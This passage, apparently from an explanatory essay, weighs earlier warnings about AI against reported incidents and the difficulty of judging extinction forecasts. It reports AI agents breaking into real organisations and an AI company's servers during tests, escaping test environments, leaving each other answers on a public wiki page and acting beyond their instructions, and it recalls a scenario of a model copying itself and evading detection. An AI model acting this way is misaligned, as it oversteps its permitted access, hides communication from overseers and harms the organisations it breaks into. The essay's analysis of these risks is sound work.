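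There were other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Infostart adds that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki page in the spring to leave each other answers.

These events support some earlier insider warnings better than others:

| Earlier warning | How the incidents bear on it |
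|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2023: OpenAI's security couldn't stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets | Very little, because the agents got out and no spy got in |
| Leike, 2024: safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI | Some support, but a failure two years later can't show what the company's priorities were in 2024 |
| Open letter by 13 current and former AI employees, June 2024: people could lose control of autonomous AI systems | Good support for a temporary loss of control, but not for the extinction that the letter said might follow |
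| Coxon, September 2026: AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | None as a prediction, because he made it after the attack |

*AI 2027* gave a more specific scenario, in which a company's safety team finds by January 2027 that its newest model could probably hack into AI servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection if it escaped. The July agents broke into an AI company's servers about six months before that date. Nobody has reported that they copied themselves, and Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, so one part of the prediction came true early and the rest remains open.

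Newport blames the attack on negligence. He says OpenAI took a common technology, gave it dangerous features, removed its restrictions and released it with poor containment, like a company sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He may be right about OpenAI, but carelessness doesn't fully explain the incident, because the agents also did things nobody had told them to do, as people who warned about loss of control had predicted. The incident is evidence against the view that AI agents would stay within their instructions. It does little to settle the dispute between Newport and Coxon, since both think companies in a hurry will cause harm, and Newport expects "more cyber mayhem" even without superintelligence.

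One of Newport's readers argued that the beliefs of OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the only cause of the problem, because models from Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 had also escaped from test environments. If the reader is right, Newport's remedy of getting OpenAI and Anthropic to stop pursuing superintelligence might not be enough.

### Claims that no record has tested

The records and incidents test claims about how fast AI is improving, whether agents will break rules in pursuit of a goal, and whether developers will notice in time. They don't test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. A person could be right about all three claims and still be wrong about extinction, which also depends on what such a system would try to do and whether people could stop it.

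Waiting will do little to show which forecasters of extinction are more accurate. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare their forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival may be only weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1 per cent. The first therefore gives survival a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent. If everyone is still alive ten years later, a listener who had trusted them equally should put the odds that the first was the better judge at 90 to 99, or a 48 per cent chance.

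In its tournament, FRI found no clear link between how accurately people predicted near-term events and how worried they were about human extinction. So a listener who picks out the forecasters with the best records on benchmarks will still find both worried and unworried people among them.
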